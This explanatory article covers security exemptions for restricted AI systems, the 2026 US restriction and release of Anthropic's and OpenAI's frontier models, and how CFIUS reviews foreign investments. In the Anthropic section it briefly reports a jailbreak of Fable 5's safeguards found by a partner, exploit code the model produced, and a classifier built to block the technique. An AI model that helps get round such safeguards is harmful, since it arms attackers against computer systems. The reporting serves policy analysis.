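# Accountable exemption processes for restricted AI systems

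## Case-by-case security exemptions and the AI rules that contain them

Governments sometimes bar or limit the release, sale, export or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system on security grounds. Officials usually keep the power to grant exemptions, which are decisions that a restriction will not apply to a named person, use or product. Regulators of broadcasting, medicine and aviation have granted exemptions for decades, and lawyers have argued for about as long over how to stop them from becoming favors. Exemptions for AI are more recent. In 2026 the US government began deciding, case by case and mostly out of public view, who could use some of the most capable models.

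### Why rules have exemptions

A general rule covers everyone who fits its description, while an order, the American administrative law term for a decision on one case, binds or frees only the party it names. Agencies rely on general rules because they don't have time to work through every case from scratch. But they write those rules mostly for cases that haven't happened yet, and some of those cases turn out not to fit. In *Unrules*, a study of how US regulators lift obligations, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) describe two remedies. A drafter can write an exception for a whole category into the rule, or an official can grant a case-by-case exemption, which releases one party at a time once the rule is in force.

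Emergencies and new technologies are the obvious cases where existing rules fit poorly. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (2018) gives an example of each: the federal transit agency's relief from several requirements after Hurricane Sandy, and the flexibility regulators have needed to deal with drones. The power to make such exceptions is very common. Coglianese and colleagues counted words in federal statutes and regulations and found roughly one that lifts an obligation ("waive", "exempt", "may") for every five or six that impose one ("shall", "must"). This crude measure mostly captures the authority to exempt, since the exemptions themselves rarely appear in those sources.

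The classic legal account of why the power to grant exemptions should exist, and what should limit it, comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969). A Chicago AM station had to go off the air at sunset because the rules kept its frequency clear at night for distant stations serving thinly populated areas. The station asked for an exemption, which the Commission calls a "waiver", and offered to build an antenna that would direct its signal away from those areas. The Commission refused, partly on the ground that without a waiver, the station would be breaking the rule. The judges called this a tautology, since it is true of every applicant for an exemption.

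The judges sent the request back to the Commission for better reasons, but did not order it to grant the request. They explained that an agency's freedom to govern by general rule is tied to having a "safety valve" for special circumstances, and that an application backed by real data deserves a "hard look". They also warned against letting exemptions gut the rule or granting them out of "unbridled discretion or whim". The dissenting judge thought the Commission had already looked hard enough, because the station's own filing showed interference across some 70,700 square miles, home to more than two million people.

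An exemption clause can also help a restriction survive in court. Coglianese and colleagues note that when the Supreme Court upheld the Trump administration's travel ban in 2018, it relied in part on the ban's case-by-case waivers for hardship. A rule-maker therefore has a reason to include an exemption process even if it plans to use it rarely.

### Licenses, exclusions and non-enforcement

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Coglianese and colleagues treat "license" as another name for an exemption, since in both cases an official releases one party from a prohibition. But under a licensing rule everyone in the field must apply, and approval is the ordinary way to proceed, whereas an exemption is a departure from a rule that was supposed to bind the applicant.

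Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act has a blanket exclusion for national-security uses of AI, so nobody applies for an exemption. Because no official assesses individual systems, there is no decision to explain or appeal. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, object that a government can escape the Act's safeguards just by classifying a system as a security tool.

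Non-enforcement, in which the agency leaves the rule in place but takes no action against someone who breaks it, is even less visible. American courts have treated that choice as the agency's to make since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The beneficiary gets relief but no written assurance that it will last.

### Four kinds of exemption in AI rules

The first AI example is an exemption for named institutions. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a license before any foreign national could use its newest models. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted more than 100 US institutions on an attached list from that requirement for one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter called the institutions "trusted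 partners". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, pointed out that nobody had published the criteria for getting onto the list of approved organizations.

Officials can also authorize a product regardless of who uses it. Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority may, for exceptional reasons such as public security, allow a specific high-risk system onto the market before its maker has finished the required assessment. Medical regulators have used similar shortcuts for longer, with some discouraging results. The US Food and Drug Administration created a fast route for medical devices that resemble ones already on sale, and most new devices now avoid full review. Coglianese and colleagues report that devices from that route accounted for 70% of recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009. Part of that share must reflect how many devices took the route,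 but it also shows how widely an exception can be used beyond its original purpose.

Export licenses are the most developed kind of case-by-case security exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, used to presume that it would deny licenses to ship advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. Applicants must certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance. These conditions are public and mostly measurable, but an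 exporter that meets them all qualifies only for a review, and BIS still has discretion to deny the license.

Finally, a federal agency can exempt its own use of AI. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive safeguards for a "high-impact" system (one whose output largely decides matters of rights or safety) if following them would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

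### Who can be wronged

In user access, product authorization and export licensing, officials decide on requests from outsiders. They can wrongly refuse or approve an applicant, and wrongful refusals get much more attention. A refused company knows it lost and can hire lawyers. When officials wrongly approve a company, it has no reason to complain, its competitors may never hear of the decision, and the added risk is spread thinly across everyone else.

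This imbalance makes exemptions attractive to anyone hoping to capture a regulator, which means steering official decisions toward the interests of favored firms or officials and away from the rule's purpose. Coglianese and colleagues observe that a firm's ideal is often a rule that binds its competitors but exempts the firm itself. In *Government by Waiver*, published in National Affairs, the legal scholar Richard Epstein worried that companies find it nearly impossible to oppose abuse when their survival depends on officials' goodwill. A firm that will need another exemption next year has good reason not to sue over this year's. Officials can also exploit this dependence by offering relief in exchange for concessions they had no power to demand.

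In self-exemption, the agency requests the exemption, decides whether to grant it and benefits from it, while the person whose benefit claim or photograph goes through the system takes no part. Counting exemptions reveals little, because the agency often also decides which systems the safeguards cover. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found in April 2026 that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The same department had reclassified two deployed systems as not high-impact, which removed them from the safeguards without a waiver.

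People outside the process may struggle to learn how a system treats them. Prabu and Wisniak describe a Spanish program that decided who got help with electricity bills. A civil society group asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing national security. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument and ordered access in 2025, seven years after the request. In Serbia, the public equality commissioner asked to see a welfare algorithm and met the same refusal. Neither dispute arose under the AI Act, but they show that governments can make security claims about systems far removed from defense or intelligence work.

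### Why security makes accountability harder

Much of the evidence in a security case is classified, meaning that the government has judged that disclosing it would damage national security and lets only cleared people see it. An applicant may lose because of a document it can't read. Sometimes the restriction itself is private, because BIS can tell a single company that it needs a license through an "is-informed" letter, which it does not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government did not release its June order to Anthropic, its reasons for the order, or the legal basis. Outsiders could only speculate about why it had singled out one developer.

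Officials might put a hacking tool in the wrong hands by wrongly approving a request, or deprive a company of its main product by wrongly refusing one. These risks push them toward caution or haste, depending on whom they fear more. Odd decisions can also be hard to spot, because only a handful of companies make frontier models and each case can pass for unique. A licensing office that handles thousands of requests has enough comparable cases for an odd decision to stand out.

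Officials also have unusually wide discretion, meaning freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS told a House committee that the controls on Anthropic's models had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. BIS changed its chip policy without inviting public comment, as the export-control statute permits. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covered.

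Judicial deference limits how much courts can check an agency, because judges accept its reasonable judgment and do not substitute their own. As the Wait Radio court explained, judges ordinarily presume that officials acted properly, and will uphold a badly written decision if they can follow the agency's reasoning. They usually defer further on national security, especially about predictions of danger. But this deference depends on the agency giving reasons that a judge can read. The Commission lost in 1969 because its reasons were too thin to follow, and a court has even less to review when an agency gives none.

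### Seven standards, and the case against them

The standard official advice on exemptions in general is ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017); ACUS is the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. De Mooy proposes stricter terms for frontier AI. Between them, the Wait Radio opinion and the ordinary law of fair hearings, seven standards emerge for judging a process:

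- A published test tells applicants beforehand what they must show. It guards against officials who shape the criteria around the applicant. De Mooy would have developers able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model.
- A bounded time for deciding. Delay can work as a refusal that nobody has to sign.
- Written reasons, which make an improper motive harder to hide and give a reviewer something to review.
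- A chance to answer guards against plain error. The applicant often knows best that officials have misread a test result or misunderstood who owns a customer.
- Independent review, by someone who neither made the decision nor answers to the person who did. This matters most where an agency has exempted itself.
- A public record of what officials decided, even if the evidence stays secret. It guards against quiet favors, and it shows when exemptions have become so common that the agency should rewrite the rule, as ACUS advises.
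- Equal treatment of like cases, against both favoritism and punishment. Outsiders can't check it without the public record.

Serious arguments support giving officials more freedom than this. A dangerous flaw in a released model may need a response before a hearing can be held, and the Commerce Department's spokesman defended its handling of Mythos by pointing to how much it had done "in just two weeks". An attacker could learn from written reasons where the flaw is. De Mooy, who wants published thresholds, concedes that developers can evade them by keeping training computation just under a numerical limit, or by adding capabilities afterward through methods the limit doesn't capture. Procedures also require staff, and ACUS qualifies several of its own recommendations with "to the extent practicable".

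Urgency is a good reason to restrict first and hear the company afterward, but only for a matter of weeks. The need to protect sources and methods justifies withholding evidence, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding the criteria. For decades, the government has published encryption key lengths and chip performance limits in its export controls while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Publishing a numerical threshold does make evasion easier, so officials probably need a test they can update quickly and supplement by directly evaluating what a model does.

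The hardest objection to answer is that nobody yet knows the right test for a frontier model. The Wait Radio court held that an agency whose approach is still forming may work out its standard one decision at a time, provided that it publishes the opinions. An agency that relies on private letters uses that flexibility without meeting the condition.

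## How the US government restricted and released frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, warned that it was unusually good at hacking, and held it back from wide release. Officials then argued for weeks over how strictly the government should oversee such models. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

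### What the June 2 order set up

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to build a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other security and science officials. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning how the test works.

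The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model in development is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before everyone else gets it.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or clearance for releasing a model. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but section 5(a) expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. This is narrower than the bar on licensing that a White House official later described. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA misjudged its model can't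 sue under the order.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. By then, the government had shown it could stop a release in other ways.

### The June 12 letter

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that use it for cyber defense. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment.

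Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get an individual license before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a license, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

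The letter restricted only foreigners, but it led to a shutdown for everyone because it covered deemed exports. The deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If the letter had covered only exports abroad, Anthropic could have tried blocking foreign connections. But a subscriber in Ohio might be a Canadian on a work visa, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. That evening, Anthropic turned both models off for all customers.

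The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second, the regulation 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

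The second ground is a poor fit for the letter, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the letter covered all foreigners. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis to the concern about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide license requirement.

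The first ground has its own procedure. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that, by their reading, the statute requires before officials can identify a technology as emerging (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

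More fundamentally, lawyers questioned whether using a model remotely is an export at all. A Fable 5 user types a request and receives an answer, while the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) stay on the company's servers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside the controls and were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

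The Commerce Department could answer that using a model can give away the technology inside it. In a method known as distillation, a rival copies some of a model's abilities by sending it a huge number of questions and training on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the running version as a deemed export.

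Rozenshtein offered the government another argument, that a model's answer to a hacking request might count as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. He considered the legal basis "facially plausible". But this argument applies only to particular answers, so it supports a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters don't work. In his letter, Lutnick also named the models themselves and didn't mention their answers.

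The letter was probably easiest to defend legally as it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. The part that cut off customers' access to the models depended on an interpretation that BIS's earlier guidance contradicts. The department withdrew the letter a week after a customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged it in court.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

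David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. As Rozenshtein recounts it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns. According to Semafor, officials also thought Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

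The two models' shared design supports the government's case. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a gap in those safeguards matters more than it would in a less capable model.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested whether other models could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and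 experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

These tests are good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was harmless, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could get by developing the technique further. On that point, Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own report would be more convincing than Anthropic's summary, but a few days after the June 2 order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

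### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and the two sides talked almost daily after that. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the license requirement for the more than 100 US institutions listed in the letter's Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

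The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This order makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than the safeguards. But it didn't help the public, or the foreign governments and companies that had been using the models for defense.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Accounts of the shutdown's length vary between 18 and 19 days. Both figures are defensible, because the legal restriction lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, and Fable 5 was offline for 19. The approved Mythos 5 users waited 14 days for permission, plus however long Anthropic took to reconnect them.

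Lutnick based the withdrawal on three commitments listed by Spencer Fane: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The detailed terms of those commitments have not been disclosed.

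### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source cited in the article said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24, and wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

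OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on June 26, the day of Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it was acting at the government's request and had told officials who its partners were. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

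CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced that night that the model would go public on July 9. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

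The preview lasted 13 days. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI never had to withdraw a product that customers were already using, and its earlier models stayed on sale throughout.

### The partner lists and the unpublished framework

The government remained involved in choosing users after both models returned. On July 17, CNBC reported that the government now had to approve partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI program, Daybreak. Until then, the companies had chosen their own partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) links the change to a government program called Gold Eagle. CNBC cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The report is consistent with Anthropic's June 30 statement that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to Mythos 5, even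 though the legal restriction had ended that day.

The framework that the June 2 order called for was due on August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalized it and would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked who had a copy and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

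Anthropic kept the two-level arrangement for its next models. On September 1, it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A hospital or foreign bank still needs approval to use Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version.

### The episode as an exemption process

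Lutnick's June 12 letter described how Anthropic could apply for a license. Anthropic negotiated instead, and Lutnick narrowed the restriction and then withdrew it. OpenAI also negotiated, but over a request, because it had no restriction to be exempted from.

| | Anthropic's models, June 12 to 30 | GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | Framework under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sought release | Anthropic, in almost daily talks | OpenAI, in talks and testing | The developer, if it takes part |
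| Test | "Appropriate safeguards" and the risk of diversion | None published | Classified benchmark; rest unpublished |
| Time limit | None ("until further notice") | None; OpenAI hoped for a couple of weeks | Up to 30 days before partners get access; none stated for the public |
| Reasons | Legal grounds on June 12; progress and commitments later | None published; officials deny making a decision | Assessments shared "as appropriate" |
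| Appeal | None in the letters | No formal decision to appeal | None in the order, which creates no enforceable rights |

The test was the weakest part, because "appropriate safeguards" could mean that nobody can jailbreak a model or only that doing so takes a lot of effort. The stricter reading would rule out every current model, since Anthropic concedes that perfect resistance is probably impossible. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees and warns that demanding perfect resistance may be incompatible with having useful frontier models. Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would measure how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A regulator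 could use such a scale to explain why one flaw justifies a shutdown and another doesn't, though it would need to be wary of a scale written by the companies it regulates.

Lutnick's letters also gave little explanation for the decisions. The first cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but didn't explain what such users could do with the models. The second cited "significant progress", but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. In their June 18 letter, the House members asked for the factual basis, the criteria for restoring access, the timeline, and the name of the decision-maker. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. Without an answer to that last question, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated Anthropic, which was already in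 a separate dispute with the Pentagon, as it would have treated any other company.

Spencer Fane notes that the government gave businesses built on Fable 5 no notice and no chance to comment, although they bore much of the burden.

The process was quick for a dispute that involved new technology and classified concerns. Officials met the company within three days of the restriction and lifted it in less than three weeks. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on this speed beforehand. It is one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and its engineers could meet officials every day. A small developer that received the same letter and had no representatives in Washington could only have applied for a license, with no deadline for an answer.

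### Voluntary cooperation or de facto licensing

The White House describes the arrangement as voluntary, which accurately describes the June 2 order. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also described its limited preview as voluntary, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic. There is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't simply reacting to a threat. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's shutdown.

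Critics argue that these steps amount to licensing. The fullest version of the argument is the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, who works on technology policy there. He argues that the government now determines the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, and that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. He calls the June 12 letter a stark contradiction of the order signed ten days earlier. The letter did not legally contradict the order, which left the department's export powers intact, but a developer that had read the order as a promise that dealings with the government would be voluntary could reasonably have felt misled. Conner also concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might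 have done the same.

The best evidence for the critics is an account from the government's own side. Sacks says officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and imposed the controls after it refused. A company that receives a similar request now knows that refusing may lead to controls. The administration could weaken this inference by letting a developer refuse without consequences, but no such case is publicly known.

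Calling the process voluntary also leaves no decision for OpenAI or anyone else to contest, since the White House maintains that it neither required nor granted permission. If OpenAI had applied for a license and the department had refused, the decision would have had a date and a responsible official, and OpenAI could have asked for reasons.

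## How CFIUS reviews a transaction

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) offers companies a formal filing, a deadline for each stage, officials who must sign the result, and some assurance that a cleared case will stay closed. Anthropic and OpenAI lacked these in 2026. President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, and Congress later wrote its powers into law. CFIUS doesn't grant exemptions, because a foreign purchase of an American business is lawful unless the President blocks it. But its members, like an official deciding on an exemption, must judge whether one party's plans are too dangerous to allow and whether conditions could make them safe enough.

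### The members and the filing

The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists the other voting members as the heads of State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and Justice, the US Trade Representative, and the director of the White House science office. Departments that promote trade therefore decide each case jointly with departments concerned with espionage. The Treasury appoints a lead agency for each case to negotiate any conditions.

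The Director of National Intelligence is a nonvoting member of the committee. Under the U.S. Code, the director must give the committee a threat analysis within 30 days after it accepts a full filing, and may play no other policy role. This keeps the office that assesses the threat from also deciding how to respond. When the committee clears a deal, the chair and the lead agency must certify to Congress that no security concern remains unresolved, and nobody below the rank of assistant secretary may sign the certification.

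Most filings are voluntary, but filing is mandatory for some investments in businesses that make critical technologies and for some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. Parties that file voluntarily do so to protect themselves, because CFIUS can review an unreported deal years after it closes and the President can order the buyer to sell.

The parties file either a declaration or a full notice. A declaration summarizes the deal, generally in no more than five pages, and CFIUS must respond within 30 days. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or tell the parties that it can't reach a conclusion from so little information. That last response neither clears nor blocks the deal, so the parties must decide whether to file a notice or go ahead at their own risk.

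A full notice starts a longer process, but the review period begins only when CFIUS accepts the notice. CFIUS must accept the notice or comment on it within 10 business days, but only if the parties concede that it has jurisdiction over the deal.

### From review to the President's desk

The time limits in this table come from the statute, and the counts come from CFIUS's annual report for 2025, released in August 2026.

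| Stage | Time limit | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | 140, of which CFIUS cleared 92 |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days | 207 |
| Investigation | Another 45 days | 114 |
| Extension of the investigation | 15 days, once | 8 |
| President's decision | 15 days | 2 |

Congress set most of these limits in 2018, when it lengthened the review from 30 days to 45 and added the extension. It last amended the statute in January 2021 and did not change the limits, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*.

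If the members find no unresolved risk during the review, a Treasury official tells the parties in writing that the case is over, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination not to undertake an investigation* (2020) requires. Otherwise an investigation must begin before the review period ends. A deal that would give a foreign government control goes to investigation unless the Treasury and the lead agency jointly find that the deal poses no danger.

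The extension is hard to get. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Completion or termination of investigation and report to the President* (2020), the head or deputy head of the lead agency must request it in writing and describe the "extraordinary circumstances", which the regulation defines as an event outside anyone's control or a need to protect national security. The national security criterion could cover almost any CFIUS case, so the limit on who may ask probably does more than the definition to keep extensions rare.

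At the end of an investigation, the committee can clear the deal or send it to the President. It must send the deal to the President if it recommends a prohibition or if its members can't agree. If they disagree, the chair has to set out the differing views. The President then has 15 days to announce a decision. To block a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security", and that other laws don't give enough protection. Courts can't review those findings, although the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that they can review whether the company had a fair chance to respond.

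A single filing can therefore last up to 120 days. In practice, CFIUS uses nearly all the time it has. Half of the 2025 cases that closed in investigation took 91 days or more, and the median declaration took exactly 30 days. These figures exclude government shutdowns, when the law pauses the deadlines. Three lapses in funding between October 2025 and April 2026 paused them for more than 120 days in total, so a company that filed at the wrong time could have waited twice as long as the normal maximum.

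A cleared deal has a "safe harbor," which means CFIUS and the President can reopen it only if a party gave false or incomplete information, or if a party materially breached a mitigation agreement and no other remedy would be adequate. Unreported deals don't have this protection. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of possible unreported deals, opened official inquiries into 62, and requested filings for nine.

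### The risk test applied to a telephone merger

Before it imposes conditions or refers a case to the President, CFIUS must carry out an analysis based on "credible evidence" of the risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-based analysis* (2020) divides the analysis into three parts. Threat is the foreign party's intent and capability to do harm, vulnerability is how much the nature of the American business exposes national security to harm, and consequence is what could reasonably result if the foreign party exploited that vulnerability.

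CFIUS's 2018 review of the T-Mobile and Sprint merger is a useful example because T-Mobile has disclosed that it signed a mitigation agreement. CFIUS hasn't published its analysis, but the threat, vulnerability and consequence are easy to identify. To assess the threat, officials would have looked at Deutsche Telekom, the German company that was going to control the merged firm, and at anyone able to act through it. The vulnerability was the firm's national telephone network and the personal data of its tens of millions of customers. The consequence was that a foreign intelligence service with access to that data could find out whom an American official calls and where the official spends the night.

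CFIUS has to consider the three parts together. A hostile buyer can do little damage with a bakery, but CFIUS may still need to impose conditions on a trustworthy buyer of a telephone network. The regulation sets no numerical threshold and no rule for how much of one part makes up for a lack of another.

CFIUS gave companies more guidance in July 2026 by publishing a risk matrix, which Simpson Thacher's *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026) describes. The matrix applies the three parts to eight common kinds of risk, including cybersecurity, technology transfer and a site's closeness to government facilities, and lists sample conditions. A company can use it to design a safer deal before filing, but the matrix doesn't bind CFIUS, which reserves the right to demand different terms or recommend a prohibition.

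### Negotiating and enforcing conditions

Mitigation agreements are binding conditions that a party accepts in return for approval. The lead agency negotiates them, usually once the investigation has begun. According to CFIUS's explanation of its risk framework, officials must reasonably expect the terms to work, be able to verify compliance, and be able to monitor and enforce the terms. A vague promise to behave responsibly would not qualify, because officials could not verify compliance with it.

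Typical terms from 2025 include separate computer networks, a government-approved security officer, limits on communication between the business and its foreign investor, and outside audits. Some companies must also notify the government before moving stored data and wait to hear that it doesn't object.

CFIUS can impose temporary conditions while it considers a case, and did so for two notices in 2025. It can also attach conditions to a deal the parties have abandoned, for instance to protect data until the buyer has sold its stake. As a result, the 25 notices (12%) for which CFIUS reports measures or conditions include only 15 deals that went ahead under a mitigation agreement.

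At the end of 2025, officials were monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. They made 40 site visits during the year, or about one for every six agreements. For the rest, they relied on company reports, auditors and companies' disclosures of violations. This is a weakness when a company hides a problem or is slow to report it.

In 2024, T-Mobile paid a $60 million penalty for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021 and for not reporting some of the incidents promptly, according to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. It is by far the largest penalty on the Treasury's list. Another company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, which left nobody to oversee security. A third paid $990,000 because it twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website.

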